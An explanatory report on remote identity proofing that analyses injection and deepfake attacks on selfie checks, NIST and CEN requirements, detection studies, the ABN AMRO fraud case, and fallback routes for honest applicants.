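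Refusals at each step add up. SAIC reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of liveness, face matching and document products. The median combination accepted only 46 percent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 percent of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use.

Howard and colleagues worry about how organisations respond to numbers like these. Nearly all applicants are honest, so a bank hears from the customers it refuses but seldom from the attackers it lets in, and it may feel pressure to loosen the threshold. If the software works poorly in dim rooms, the bank may have to loosen the threshold a lot to accept people who apply at night, and it then catches fewer attacks in daylight too. A test result applies only to the threshold used in the test. FIDO requires the threshold to stay fixed during its tests, but a provider could change it afterwards. A relying party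 should ask which threshold the provider uses in production and what the attack and refusal rates were at that threshold, and the contract should require the provider to report any change.

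## Detecting video that never came from the camera

Laboratories test liveness checks by holding photos, screens and masks up to a real phone. An attacker can also bypass the camera and send the provider a false video directly, which is called an injection attack. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), a specification the European standards body CEN published in November 2024, defines the attack as replacing the sample from the user's camera with another one before the software extracts features.

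An attacker can replace the camera's video in several places. On a laptop, a program called a virtual camera can appear to other software as a webcam. On a phone with an altered operating system, the bank's app may receive a stored file instead of the camera's picture. The attacker may also replace the data after it leaves the app. The false video has none of the traces of a screen or paper that many liveness checks look for.

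The ISO/IEC 30107 series, which governs liveness testing, describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system. Its tests cover only attacks at the first point, where the attacker shows something false to the sensor. Injecting video that never came from the camera is an attack at the second.

Injection is also easier to repeat. An attacker who holds a mask up to a phone has to be there for every attempt and needs a new mask for every victim, while one who has found a way to inject video into a provider's process can reuse it with another face. Biometric Update attributes this point to experts at the European Association for Biometrics. It also cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, from a market report it co-publishes. The forecast is a poor guide to how much fraud succeeds, since one automated campaign can make thousands of failed attempts.

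### How a live deepfake passes both checks

Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* why the face match and the liveness check can fail together. The attacker uses the victim's portrait to generate a video in real time.

The attacker passes the face match because the generated face resembles the portrait. They also pass the movement challenge because the generated face copies their movements live. When the app asks the applicant to turn left, the attacker turns left and the generated face does too. A random challenge stops an old recording, but not a deepfake that responds immediately.

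Deepfakes of this kind come in two forms. A face swap puts the victim's face over the attacker's in a video of the attacker. Face reenactment animates a picture of the victim with the attacker's expressions. A detector that looks for a visible join between a face and its surroundings may catch a swap but miss a reenactment, which may have no join.

Not every deepfake gets through. NIST notes that liveness checks still make the attack harder, because the forger must both get the video into the process and make it good enough to fool the check.

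### The ABN AMRO case

In 2025, a Dutch man opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, which asked applicants to submit a photo ID and verify it with a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors told the court that he got past this check with doctored images of his own face. He found some of the identity documents on social media and got others by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking people who enquired for a copy of their ID.

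So the bank's comparison of the selfie with the document failed, and any checks it ran for forged or non-live selfies didn't stop him either. DutchNews.nl doesn't report how the doctored pictures reached the bank, so he may have injected them or shown them to a camera.

ABN Amro began to investigate after one application paired a woman's ID with a selfie of a man. The bank seems to have found the fraud because the fraudster made a careless mistake, not because it could recognise a good fake. By then he had been opening accounts for months, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a Dutch news aggregator's report on the verdict. Criminals used the accounts for crimes including helpdesk fraud, in which a caller posing as a bank employee persuades people to move their money.

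In June 2026, the Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. The number of accounts had risen from 46 at the trial to 47, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). He must also pay the bank more than €13,000, about twice what prosecutors requested in March (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026). He denied knowing about the deepfakes and claimed that someone else had made the images while controlling his computer remotely.

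The bank's document check may also have let through at least one forgery. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that police arrested another suspect on 28 October. The bank in that report went to the police in May 2025, after finding that someone had opened an account with a false identity document. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect sentenced to two and a half years in June, which fits this case.

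The man had copies of other people's documents but apparently not the originals. A bank that required customers to scan the chip in a passport or identity card would have stopped him before the selfie check, however good his deepfakes were.

### What NIST requires and what it only recommends

Section 3.14 of NIST's proofing volume covers injected and forged media. A provider must meet the section's "shall" statements to comply, but the "should" statements are recommendations it can ignore.

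| | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Where the video comes from | Technical controls that increase confidence in a genuine sensor | Authenticate the sensor, or have the device attest to its own state |
| What the video shows | Analyse all submitted media for signs of manipulation | Detect forged media passively in every capture, and look for signatures of known generative tools |
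| Errors | Test the analysis software on available forgeries and on genuine media, document how many forgeries it misses, and tell relying parties on request | Add manual review to correct the software's mistakes |
| Transmission | Use only authenticated protected channels | |

NIST's examples of the first requirement are detecting a virtual camera, a device emulator (software that imitates a phone on a computer) and a jailbroken device (a phone with the manufacturer's restrictions removed). These warning signs don't prove fraud, since some honest people jailbreak their phones. The provider usually collects them with software running on the applicant's own device, and an attacker who controls the device may be able to change what that software reports.

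A protected channel is an encrypted connection in which each end has verified the identity of the other. It stops someone from changing Ana's video on its way to the provider, but it doesn't help if the video was already fake when it left the phone.

The largest gap in section 3.14 is that it sets no maximum error rate, whereas NIST sets one of 10 percent for document software and 7 percent for liveness checks. A provider whose software missed 80 percent of injected deepfakes could meet section 3.14 as long as it had the other controls and documented that rate. The liveness limit doesn't cover injected deepfakes, because NIST bases it on tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, which exclude injection.

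Providers must also work out how often their software wrongly flags genuine media, but they have to document and share only how often it misses forgeries. A relying party therefore has to ask separately how many honest applicants the software turns away.

NIST may have left out a limit because there was no settled way to test against one. A figure like 7 percent means little unless laboratories agree on which attacks to try, and CEN had published its test only eight months before NIST published the final text. That is a fair reason for not setting a number in 2025, but it will become weaker as laboratories gain experience with the test.

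NIST's section 3.14 doesn't name CEN/TS 18099 or any other test for injection, though a vendor may tell buyers that NIST cites it. NIST's requirements on biometrics do name the ISO/IEC standards for testing face matching and liveness. A CEN/TS 18099 result can be useful evidence that a provider has the controls in section 3.14, but a provider can meet that section without one.

### How the European test works

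CEN/TS 18099 separates the *method* of an injection attack, which is how the false data get in, from the *instrument*, which is the false data themselves, such as a deepfake video. A product can defend against the method, for example by detecting a virtual camera, or against the instrument, by analysing the picture. Picture analysis alone depends on recognising each new kind of deepfake, and defending only against the method leaves a product unprotected once an attacker finds an unfamiliar way in.

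The laboratory attacks the product with a range of methods and instruments, and also tests whether it accepts genuine users. It then rates how hard the attacks were, taking into account the time, expertise and equipment needed, knowledge of the product, and access to the product and to the victim's biometric data. CEN distinguishes between developing an attack and carrying it out, which matters because an attack that took a specialist weeks to develop may take anyone else minutes to repeat.

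The rating also determines the level of the test. iBeta, an American testing laboratory, announced in 2026 that it would test products up to Level 3. Its assistant director, David Yambay, explained the levels in a sponsored post, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), giving the scores from memory. Level 2, called "Substantial", covers attacks that score up to about 39, such as virtual webcams and emulators. Level 3, called "High", also covers attacks that score up to about 49, including those that alter the phone's operating system.

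Yambay calls this method "a little bit future proof", because an attack's score falls as the expertise or access it requires becomes easier to get. But an attack that counts as High in 2026 could count as Substantial in 2028, and a product that passed at Level 2 in 2026 may never have been tested against it. Buyers therefore have reason to check the test date as well as the level.

The specification leaves out four things:

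- presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers;
- attacks at other points in the biometric system, such as tampering with stored templates;
- the soundness of cryptographic hardware, such as the secure chip in a phone;
- injected media that the product rejects because of poor quality.

The last exclusion is sensible, since a vendor might otherwise get credit for stopping a blurred video that nobody would use. The third is more awkward, because a provider can rely on a phone's secure chip to confirm that the device hasn't been altered, and the laboratory won't check whether that chip works.

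A laboratory doesn't have to test the injection detector separately. Yambay says iBeta counts a success for the system if any part of it stops the attack. That suits a company buying the whole system, but not one that wants to use the vendor's detector in its own app, because the vendor's app, which its customers won't use, may have stopped the attacks in the test.

ETSI's rules for trust services already require injection testing, and Yambay says a coming European deadline is pushing vendors towards it. Biometric Update describes CEN/TS 18099 as the only formal specification for this testing now in operation. The specification is provisional. CEN initially limited its validity to three years and will ask its members after two whether to make it a full European standard.

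An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is meant to follow the European one. Yambay expects it in 2027, with more comprehensive tests, but says many details are still under discussion. In mid-2026, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* was still a working draft with the same scope and exclusions as the European text. Drafts normally need several more rounds of comment and voting before publication, so 2027 looks optimistic. Until the standard is published, a buyer outside Europe who wants an independent injection test will probably have to ask specifically for the European test.

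### Checking the camera

Three recent studies tried to detect injected video, each from different evidence: the camera's behaviour, the phone's movement or the face in the video. Researchers from companies that sell identity or face recognition technology worked on all three.

Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, examined how cameras respond to changes in settings, without analyzing the picture. They work at Verigram, an identity verification firm in Kazakhstan, and studied people who verify themselves in a web browser. The web page requests several changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate. It records each request, what the browser reported, what the camera did and how long the change took. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual one often responds faster or reports a change that it hasn't made.

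No single sign is reliable across so many phones, browsers and cameras, so they trained machine learning models on the combination. Their data came from 32,812 sessions, of which 30,000 were genuine and 2,812 were attacks. They trained on 60 percent of the sessions, used 20 percent for tuning and tested on the rest. Applied to the usual 10,000 applicants, with 100 of them using a virtual camera, their results would look like this:

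| Share of virtual cameras accepted | Share of genuine users refused | Attacks accepted, out of 100 | Honest people refused, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 10 | about 1,445 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 1 | about 6,760 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | about 0 | about 9,080 |

Even at its most lenient setting, the detector rejects one honest user in seven. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues therefore recommend using it as one layer among several. They also report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results. A bank could use the detector's score to decide who gets a further check, but not to refuse people outright.

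The 91.7 percent figure, from the strictest setting, is also unreliable. The test set contained only about 560 attacks, so missing even one would exceed the 0.1 percent limit. The model therefore had to catch every attack, and the figure depends on the single hardest one to detect.

The detector might do worse against software it hasn't seen. The researchers could identify the virtual camera software in only about a quarter of the attack sessions, and they split the sessions into training and test sets without reserving any program for testing. The test therefore measures how well the detector recognises programs like those it was trained on. The detector might also do worse on unusual computers. The data contained 225 attacks from Linux computers but only nine genuine Linux sessions, so the detector may have learned to treat camera behaviour on Linux as suspicious in itself.

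Attackers could also make a virtual camera imitate a real one's delays. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues think this would probably take more effort than it would be worth. That may be true for someone opening one account, but it is less convincing for a gang that would do the work once and reuse it hundreds of times. The method doesn't address attacks that replace the video without a virtual camera, so those require other security measures.

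### Checking the movement of the phone

Rantahalvari and colleagues, most of them at the Finnish vendor Candour, used the phone's motion sensors to detect such video. People move the phone in similar ways when they take a selfie. They raise it until it is nearly vertical, hold it steady for about a second after the picture, and then tilt it back. If a video comes from an emulator on a desktop computer, this movement may be missing or may not match the video.

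They recorded 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 people, all seated and using the same model of phone. They then trained detectors on genuine captures only and tried them on stand-ins for three kinds of attack:

- In six recordings, the phone lay on a table or a mount while another device showed it a face. Most of the detectors rejected every one.
- In 11 recordings, someone held the phone and pointed it at another screen. The best detector accepted two of them, or 18 percent.
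- In 18 genuine recordings, the researchers shifted the moment of the selfie by up to three seconds, to imitate a video that is out of step with the phone. The best detector still accepted 68 percent.

Averaged over the three kinds, the detector that accepted the fewest attacks let through 32 percent of them and refused 2.4 percent of genuine users. Another refused no genuine users but accepted 44 percent of the attacks. These percentages come from 35 recordings, none of them a real injection attack, so they are initial evidence that motion contains a useful signal but can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

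The method would probably fail against an attacker who holds a real phone with an altered operating system, because the attacker's movements are genuine while the phone supplies a false video. Rantahalvari and colleagues excluded that attack from their study for this reason. Other attackers might send false motion data along with the false video, as earlier researchers did on Android phones, although some of their techniques no longer work. The method could also reject honest applicants who are lying down, or who put the phone on a stand because their hands shake. Rantahalvari and colleagues tested neither situation.

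A different model could also use the recordings to tell the 30 participants apart, with an equal error rate of about 1 percent within one session on one phone. NIST lists the angle at which someone holds a phone as an example of a biometric characteristic, so a provider that collects motion data to recognise people will probably need their explicit consent.

### Checking the face against the registered photo

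Amada and colleagues, at the Japanese technology company NEC and the University of Tokyo, analysed the face itself. Their system uses a trusted photo of the person who is supposed to be in the video, which an identity check has but most deepfake detectors don't. A face recognition model computes a template for each frame, and the system measures how much the template changes between frames and how far it is from the template of the registered photo. A real face should give fairly steady templates, while a generated one may drift or flicker in ways that people don't notice.

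The detector was trained on 403 real and 850 fake videos from a Korean dataset. The reported measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the detector gives a random fake video a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50 percent.

The detector scored about 96 percent on other people from its training dataset, but 76, 85 and 80 percent on three datasets it hadn't trained on. An existing detector that looks at single frames and doesn't use the registered photo scored 84, 93 and 80 percent on the same three. Using the photo therefore didn't give the new detector an overall advantage on fakes from unfamiliar sources.

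The new detector did much better on poor-quality images. Under the heaviest blur, it lost about four points on the first of those datasets, while the existing detector lost 29, which left it close to guessing. This may matter more to a bank than the results on clean video, because customers use many different phones in many different rooms.

The study's test videos came from older generation methods, and newer ones may keep a face's identity steadier, which would remove the flicker that the detector relies on. The "registered" photos were frames from other videos of the same person. The portrait on Ana's licence is smaller, older and perhaps covered by a hologram, so the comparison would probably be noisier. The researchers also assume that the registered photo is genuine, so the method can't catch a cheat who puts his own portrait on a forged licence.

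A bank would still need to know how many deepfakes got through at the threshold it used, which an AUC doesn't show. Combining the three approaches would help where they fail on different attacks. But an altered phone in an attacker's hand could defeat the first two at once, because it moves normally and doesn't need a virtual camera. The provider would then depend on recognising the deepfake from the picture.

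### Whether to require attestation

Device attestation gives the provider evidence of the phone's state, so the provider doesn't have to infer it from the phone's behaviour. When Ana starts to apply, her phone signs a statement that, for example, its operating system is unaltered and the bank's genuine app is running. The bank checks the signature much as it would check one on a mobile licence, but the certificate comes from the phone's manufacturer.

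The case for requiring attestation is strong. Deepfake detectors have to be retrained as generators improve, but a better generator doesn't help anyone forge the phone's signature. An attacker could still point an unaltered phone at a screen, but that is a presentation attack, for which there are established tests and a NIST limit. Attestation would also make injection harder to scale, since each session would need a real phone.

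Attestation wouldn't end injection, because researchers and criminals find flaws that let them alter a phone while it still passes, and old phones stop getting the updates that would fix those flaws. A stronger version would have the camera sign each picture. Biometric Update reports that experts consider this technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon, partly because many webcams and other consumer cameras have no protection.

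A strict requirement would also exclude many honest people:

- **Open devices.** Some people replace their phone's operating system for privacy, or to keep an old phone working. To the bank, their phone can look the same as an attacker's.
- **Browsers.** A web page generally can't get the same assurance about a camera as an app can, least of all about a webcam plugged into a laptop. Nearly 10 percent of the genuine sessions in the study by Kurmankhojayev and colleagues came from desktop computers and laptops, and all of them took place in a browser. Under a strict rule, every one of those users would have needed an app.
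- **Older phones.** Some lack the hardware, and their owners are more likely to be poor or elderly. A benefits agency can't tell these people to buy a new phone.
- **Dependence on phone makers.** Apple and Google would largely decide which devices count as genuine. If one of them changed its rules or made a mistake, a bank could find itself refusing thousands of customers overnight, and a government would depend on two foreign or private companies to decide who can apply for a benefit online.

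NIST therefore seems right, for now, to recommend attestation without requiring it, but a provider that ignores the recommendation should have to explain why to its relying parties. Most applicants who use a recent phone and the bank's app could supply attestation without noticing. The bank can ask for it whenever the device supports it and use another process for everyone else.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are attackers who plan to inject a video. If none of them can supply evidence that their video came from a camera, and 10 percent of the honest applicants can't either, then 100 attackers and 990 honest people would take the other route. About one in 11 people on that route would be an attacker, compared with one in 100 overall, so each hour staff spent checking those applications would catch far more fraud than an hour spent checking applications at random.

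This works only if the other route is harder to cheat. If it uses the same selfie and the same software, attackers will choose old phones and browsers, just as forgers can submit a photo of a card when a bank accepts either a photo or a signed credential. The bank could ask applicants with old phones or browsers to scan their passport chip, if the phone can read one, and then have a trained employee see them by video or in person.

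## Proofing by video call, by post or in person

Some applicants can't pass an automated face check or don't want to take one. NIST lets them reach IAL2 in other ways, for instance by showing their face to a trained employee or returning a code from a letter. On a video call, a good AI-generated deepfake can fool the employee as well as the software, because the employee is judging images from the applicant's own camera. But fake images don't change where a letter is delivered, and an applicant at a counter has to appear in person.

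### What an agent does on a video call

In a remote attended session, Ana would hold up her licence to a *proofing agent*, an employee the provider has vetted and trained. NIST requires her to stay in view during every step, which makes it harder for someone else to take her place partway through. The video must be good enough for the agent to inspect the licence and compare her face with the photo on it. The provider may record the call only if it tells Ana first and she agrees.

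On a live call, the agent can ask Ana to tilt the card and watch the hologram change, which a photo doesn't allow. NIST's guidance to the previous edition, *A.10 IAL2 Remote Identity Proofing*, mentions holographic coatings and colour-shifting inks as features that agents may be able to check this way, but calls remote checks of documents "particularly challenging". NIST now recommends that software also examine the card, for example before the call.

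The rules on injected and forged media also cover video calls, and NIST adds two requirements. Providers must train agents to look for signs of manipulated video, such as long delays, poor synchronisation, and inconsistent skin tone or resolution. They must also include random cues, such as asking the applicant to move or to pass an object between the camera and their face. A live face swap may make a visible mistake when it has to redraw a partly hidden face.

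*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested random gestures against real-time face swaps in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some attacks. Some gestures made the swaps easier to detect, but others gave little or no benefit, so providers can't assume that every cue works. The time each session took to validate a gesture separated attacks from genuine users with an AUC of 73 percent, where guessing gives 50. This signal is too weak to justify refusing anyone, and it could count against applicants who move slowly or have trouble hearing instructions.

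As with staff who review documents, NIST requires an annual assessment of agents who compare faces but sets no maximum error rate. Their training must reflect realistic attacks, such as impersonation by a twin or other relative of the person on the card. Providers must give relying parties their assessment procedures on request, and relying parties should also ask for the agents' scores.

### How well people spot fake faces

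Recent experiments suggest that untrained viewers are unreliable at spotting fake video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of someone speaking. Some clips were real, and the others were made by seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the real clips. They recognised more of the fakes in two other recent datasets, 74.5 and 69.8 percent. Those datasets include altered or animated faces, which are closer to what an impostor would use on a live call.

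In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people recognised 72 percent of deepfake videos and 79 percent of real ones. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) asked 24 people to decide whether the speaker was a particular named person, which is closer to the proofing agent's task. They judged 73 percent of the fakes and 88 percent of the genuine clips correctly, but their accuracy fell to 54 percent on a set of difficult videos.

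Suppose that agents at Ana's bank did only as well as these viewers, and that 100 of 10,000 applicants showed them a fake face.

| Study | Fakes accepted, out of 100 | Honest people doubted, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues (new video generators) | about 47 | about 2,380 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | about 28 | about 2,080 |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | about 27 | about 1,190 |

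All three results are far worse than NIST's limit for liveness software, which must accept fewer than 7 percent of attacks. The comparison is unfair to agents, because the viewers watched clips and couldn't ask anyone to turn their head. Live face swaps may also look worse than clips that a generator had minutes to produce. But people can be fooled in live calls too. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* cites a widely reported case in which someone authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer.

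Shykula and colleagues describe the viewers' 52.6 percent as near chance, which slightly understates their ability. Someone who guessed at random and called 76 percent of all clips real would have caught only 24 percent of the fakes. People do better than guessing, but not well enough to make the decision alone. Software may not make up the difference, since nine published detectors scored AUCs of only 44 to 70 percent on the same clips.

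Agents also can't rely on their own confidence. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people made more mistakes on fake videos than on real ones but were equally confident about both. A provider could test its agents by mixing known deepfakes into their normal queue of calls. This would show how many they catch when nearly every caller is honest, which an annual classroom test can't.

NIST also lets an agent compare a selfie with the portrait later, without a call, but only if the provider has run liveness and document presence checks. The agent then can't ask the person to move. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake face images, many of which found that untrained people performed close to chance at spotting them.

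Agents may be more useful against frauds that involve no fake face. WebID's *Falscher Job, echtes Konto*, a December 2026 press release from a company that sells video identification, describes criminals who use fake job offers and a video call to get unsuspecting people to open accounts for money laundering. The face and the identity card are real, so a deepfake detector cannot catch the fraud. An agent trained to spot coercion can ask why the applicant wants the account and who told them to open it.

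### Germany's video calls

German banks have used video identification under a 2017 circular from BaFin, the financial regulator. Health insurers also used it to give people access to electronic medical records. In August 2022, Martin Tschirsich of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that he could fool six video identification services.

In *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident*, erdgeist (2022) reports deceiving both human operators and software with manipulated video, using simple means rather than polished deepfakes. He then opened the health record of a test person who knew about the experiment, including prescriptions and diagnoses. In principle, the same weakness exposed the records of 73 million people with public health insurance. The federal data protection commissioner had objected in 2020 to using video identification for such sensitive data, but the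 government had responded to warnings by saying it knew of no concrete security incident.

The demonstration shows that the attack worked, but not how often criminals had used it, and the club was campaigning against the technology. Still, its evidence was strong enough for gematik, the organisation responsible for Germany's digital health network, to ban video identification there within days.

The ban on operator video calls is still in place. The list of accepted methods in gematik (2025), agreed with the federal cybersecurity office (BSI), includes the chip in the national identity card, the health card with its PIN, and visits to a post office, insurer, embassy or notary. The only selfie-style product on the list, from Nect, also reads the chip.

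heise online's *eHealth*, an interview with Nect's founder, Bennet Jürgens, explains that the product combines automated video analysis with the chip and works only in an app. Jürgens says this makes false video harder to inject than in a browser. By that account, the BSI had not yet formally reviewed the product, because the tests for doing so weren't ready.

Banks moved more slowly. PayTechLaw's *Video identification* describes a German finance ministry draft of April 2024 that would give video calls a firmer legal basis as a "bridging technology" and require firms to offer electronic ID alongside them. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Vorschläge zur Einführung einer Rechtsverordnung zur Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV-E)* (2024) still listed the text as a draft in June 2026 and records the banks' association's request to keep the 2017 procedure. By contrast, the Bavarian Interior Ministry's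 *Anlage 1* (2025) bars the firms it covers from using the procedure until further notice.

The EU's coming rules would make video calls even more of a fallback to electronic ID. AMLA's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), a consultation draft, allows remote document checks only if electronic ID is unavailable or the firm can't reasonably expect the customer to provide it. The firm would have to be able to explain to its supervisor why the customer couldn't use electronic ID, and would have to stop the process if it had any doubt about the customer's identity. The EBF, which represents European banks, asked in May 2026 to keep existing remote methods until the new EU identity tools are fully in place. That request is reasonable because most countries' identity wallets are late, but a bank that builds a new video service now may not use it for long.

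### A code in the post

A mailed code protects against forged images in a way that a video call can't. The code has at least six random digits and goes to the address on Ana's licence, once an authoritative source has confirmed that address. If a forger makes a perfect picture of her licence and leaves her address unchanged, the code goes to Ana, who may wonder why it came. If the forger changes the address, it should no longer match the state's record.

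When proofing relies on a code sent by post, a gang with 1,000 stolen identities has to collect letters from 1,000 addresses or redirect them. Under NIST's rules, the code works once and lasts at most 21 days if sent to an address in the contiguous United States, or 30 days elsewhere. A code sent by text message lasts ten minutes. The longer limit for post gives honest people more time, but it also gives a thief in the household longer to find the letter.

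A fraudster could use generative AI to write or voice a convincing message asking Ana to read out the code, but the technology doesn't help a relative open her post or a thief redirect it. If an organisation considers interception likely and harmful, NIST tells it to offer other methods or add controls.

German health insurers are going back to letters, according to heise online. Jürgens, who sells the biometric alternative, objects that intercepting a letter is easier than cheating a biometric check. That may be true for an attacker who lives with the victim, but it is less convincing for one in another country.

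If an applicant skips automated face matching, the provider must also record whether it used a mailed code or a visual comparison of faces, so that relying parties can treat the two methods differently. A mailed code works poorly for people who have just moved, have no fixed address or need money this week.

### At a counter or a kiosk

At IAL3, a proofing agent attends the on-site session, and the provider's equipment, not the applicant's camera, captures the biometric sample. The agent must look for unnatural materials such as glue or putty and make sure the sample comes from the applicant.

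If Ana later denies having enrolled, or loses access to her account, the provider can use the biometric sample to check whether she is the person who attended. She must also receive her first authenticator, such as a security key, during an attended on-site session. If that happens on another day, the provider compares a new sample with the stored one. The comparison prevents an accomplice from collecting the key in her place, but it means people who dislike face scans can't avoid biometrics at this level.

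Generative AI can still help an attacker design a forged card to present in person, but the proofing agent can touch the card. NIST also requires providers to supply tools such as magnifiers and ultraviolet lamps where the type of document calls for them. The attacker has to send someone to each appointment, and that person risks arrest. A look-alike with a genuine stolen card may still pass, because the agent may misjudge the match.

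In the kiosk version, the agent watches remotely over high-resolution video. The agent must take part while the kiosk collects and checks the evidence and verifies the applicant, and must be able to see everything the applicant does. Scanners built into the kiosk read chips and fingerprints. Technicians must inspect the kiosk regularly, because a criminal who tampered with it could make injection attacks possible again. NIST's *A.8 Supervised Remote Identity Proofing*, from the guidance to the previous edition, explains that the kiosks were meant to reach people in remote locations.

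An applicant who can't finish an IAL2 process online can get help in person, and the provider doesn't need an IAL3 counter for this. Login.gov has let people start on the website and show their ID at a post office. NIST supports this with a *continuation code*, a long random code that the applicant can print and bring to link the visit to the online application. Post offices are closer to many people than a specialist enrolment centre, but the provider has to pay for staff time, and the applicant has to pay for travel and may lose a morning's wages.

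### When an honest applicant fails

A NIST slide briefing on the new edition says that providers must have a process for exceptions but can choose its form. The standard only recommends trusted referees, so a buyer can't assume that every compliant provider employs them. NIST lists people who may need a referee, including older and disabled people, homeless people, victims of identity theft or natural disasters, and people with no bank account or little internet access.

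If Ana has recently changed her name, for example, a trusted referee can examine her marriage certificate. If no suitable record exists, the referee may compare her details across several documents. The provider must record why it used a referee, what the referee saw and the reasons for any refusal.

Generative AI makes some of this evidence less useful. A lease or a letter from an employer may have no security features, and anyone can now produce a professional-looking one. NIST requires referees to check additional documents only as far as the documents allow. A referee would learn more by calling the employer on an independently found number than by examining the letter closely.

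An *applicant reference* is a person who vouches for the applicant, such as a social worker who knows a homeless claimant. References can confirm a detail, a circumstance or, when documents are missing, the applicant's identity. They must first pass identity proofing at the applicant's level or higher, and the provider must explain their legal liability. Services that enrol people under 18 have to accept references.

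Better image generators don't make a reference less reliable, but a reference can lie or take a bribe. The provider has to record who vouched for whom, which lets it look for one reference behind an unusual number of accounts. Someone who runs a shelter may have good reason to vouch for 40 people, so the provider should ask questions rather than block the accounts automatically.

The safeguards must also help people whose identity someone else has used. The notice that the provider sends after enrolment must give the date, the name of the service and instructions for disputing the enrolment. At IAL2 and IAL3, the notice must go to a validated postal address or phone number, and NIST recommends post. An impostor's account may already be open by the time Ana reads the notice, so a bank should limit transfers until she has had time to respond.

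Providers must also offer a way to complain about failures and delays, make it easy to find, and check that it resolves problems. A phone line that only tells people to retake the selfie would do little to help someone whose face the software keeps rejecting.

### Excluded claimants and stolen benefits

Some evidence supports the claim that strict remote checks exclude poor, old and disabled people. In the DHS evaluations, active liveness systems wrongly refused older people about twice as often as younger ones, and the median combination of products accepted fewer than half of genuine users. These tests don't show how many claimants give up on a real service, or how many never start because they have no suitable phone.

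Supporters of stricter checks point to the size of the losses. In a public comment on NIST's draft, Turbeville argued that forged documents can be indistinguishable from real ones, so only live biometrics and a search for duplicate faces can stop fraud at scale. Turbeville also argued that preventing federal fraud losses of more than $200 billion to $500 billion a year would pay for better help for people who fail the checks. Savings could be spent that way, but the figure covers far more than identity fraud, so much of the loss would remain even if every selfie check worked perfectly.

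Poor people suffer both when an impostor diverts a benefit and when an agency wrongly rejects them, so loosening the checks for everyone isn't obviously kinder to claimants. It is better to keep the check strict where money can move and to make the other routes work.

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 older claimants. If trusted referees resolve 95 percent of those cases within a few days, ten people still have a serious problem, compared with all 200 if there is no other route. At 15 minutes each, 200 calls would take 50 hours of staff time, not counting travel, training or repeat appointments.

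The agency can also reduce the harm of delay. If Ana already receives payments and wants to change her bank account, the agency can keep paying into the old account while it checks the new one, as long as she can still use the old one. New claimants have no old account on file, so they need a quick appointment more than a letter that may take days.

ABBL (2026), Luxembourg's bankers' association, asked the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to allow other ways of verifying refugees and vulnerable people, with or without documents. Regulators can allow this safely only if each alternative has its own fraud controls. Otherwise impostors will claim to lack documents so that they face a weaker check.

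## Measuring the whole process and watching accounts after enrolment

A forger who wants an account in Ana's name only has to get through the bank's whole process once. To judge that process, the bank has to combine the error rates of its checks, allow for repeated attempts, and find out what happens in accounts after they open.

### Multiplying the error rates

NIST lets document software accept up to 10 percent of forgeries and requires that fewer than 7 percent of impostors' faces get past the liveness check and the matcher. If the two checks fail independently, a system at both limits would accept 0.7 percent of impostors who present forged documents (0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007).

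A low success rate per attempt gives less protection when a forger can keep trying. If p is the chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.007, a forger has about a 7 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 50 percent chance in a hundred.

Even 0.7 percent is close to the bank's best case, because many attackers need to beat only one of the two checks. The table assumes that the software accepts 90 percent of genuine licences and 96 percent of genuine live faces, and that the attacker has enough of Ana's details to match outside records.

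| Attacker presents | Has to fool | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged licence with Ana's portrait, and a fake of her face | Both checks | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| Ana's real licence, stolen, and a fake of her face | The face check | 6.3% | 48% | Over 99% |
| A forged licence with his own portrait, and his own face | The document check | 9.6% | 64% | Over 99% |

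The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A forger who resubmits a rejected picture will probably be rejected again, which helps the bank. But if seven methods in every thousand always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 0.7 percent, and a gang that tries a hundred different methods has about an even chance of finding one that works. It can then reuse that method until the bank notices.

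The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly what a fraudulent account costs. At OnlyFake's $15 per document, a forger with a 0.7 percent chance of success per attempt would spend about $2,100 on documents for each success, while one who used his own portrait would spend about $156. These figures leave out stolen data, phones and the forger's time. If a new account can move only $500 in its first month, the first forger would lose money, but the second might not.

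### When one weakness defeats several checks

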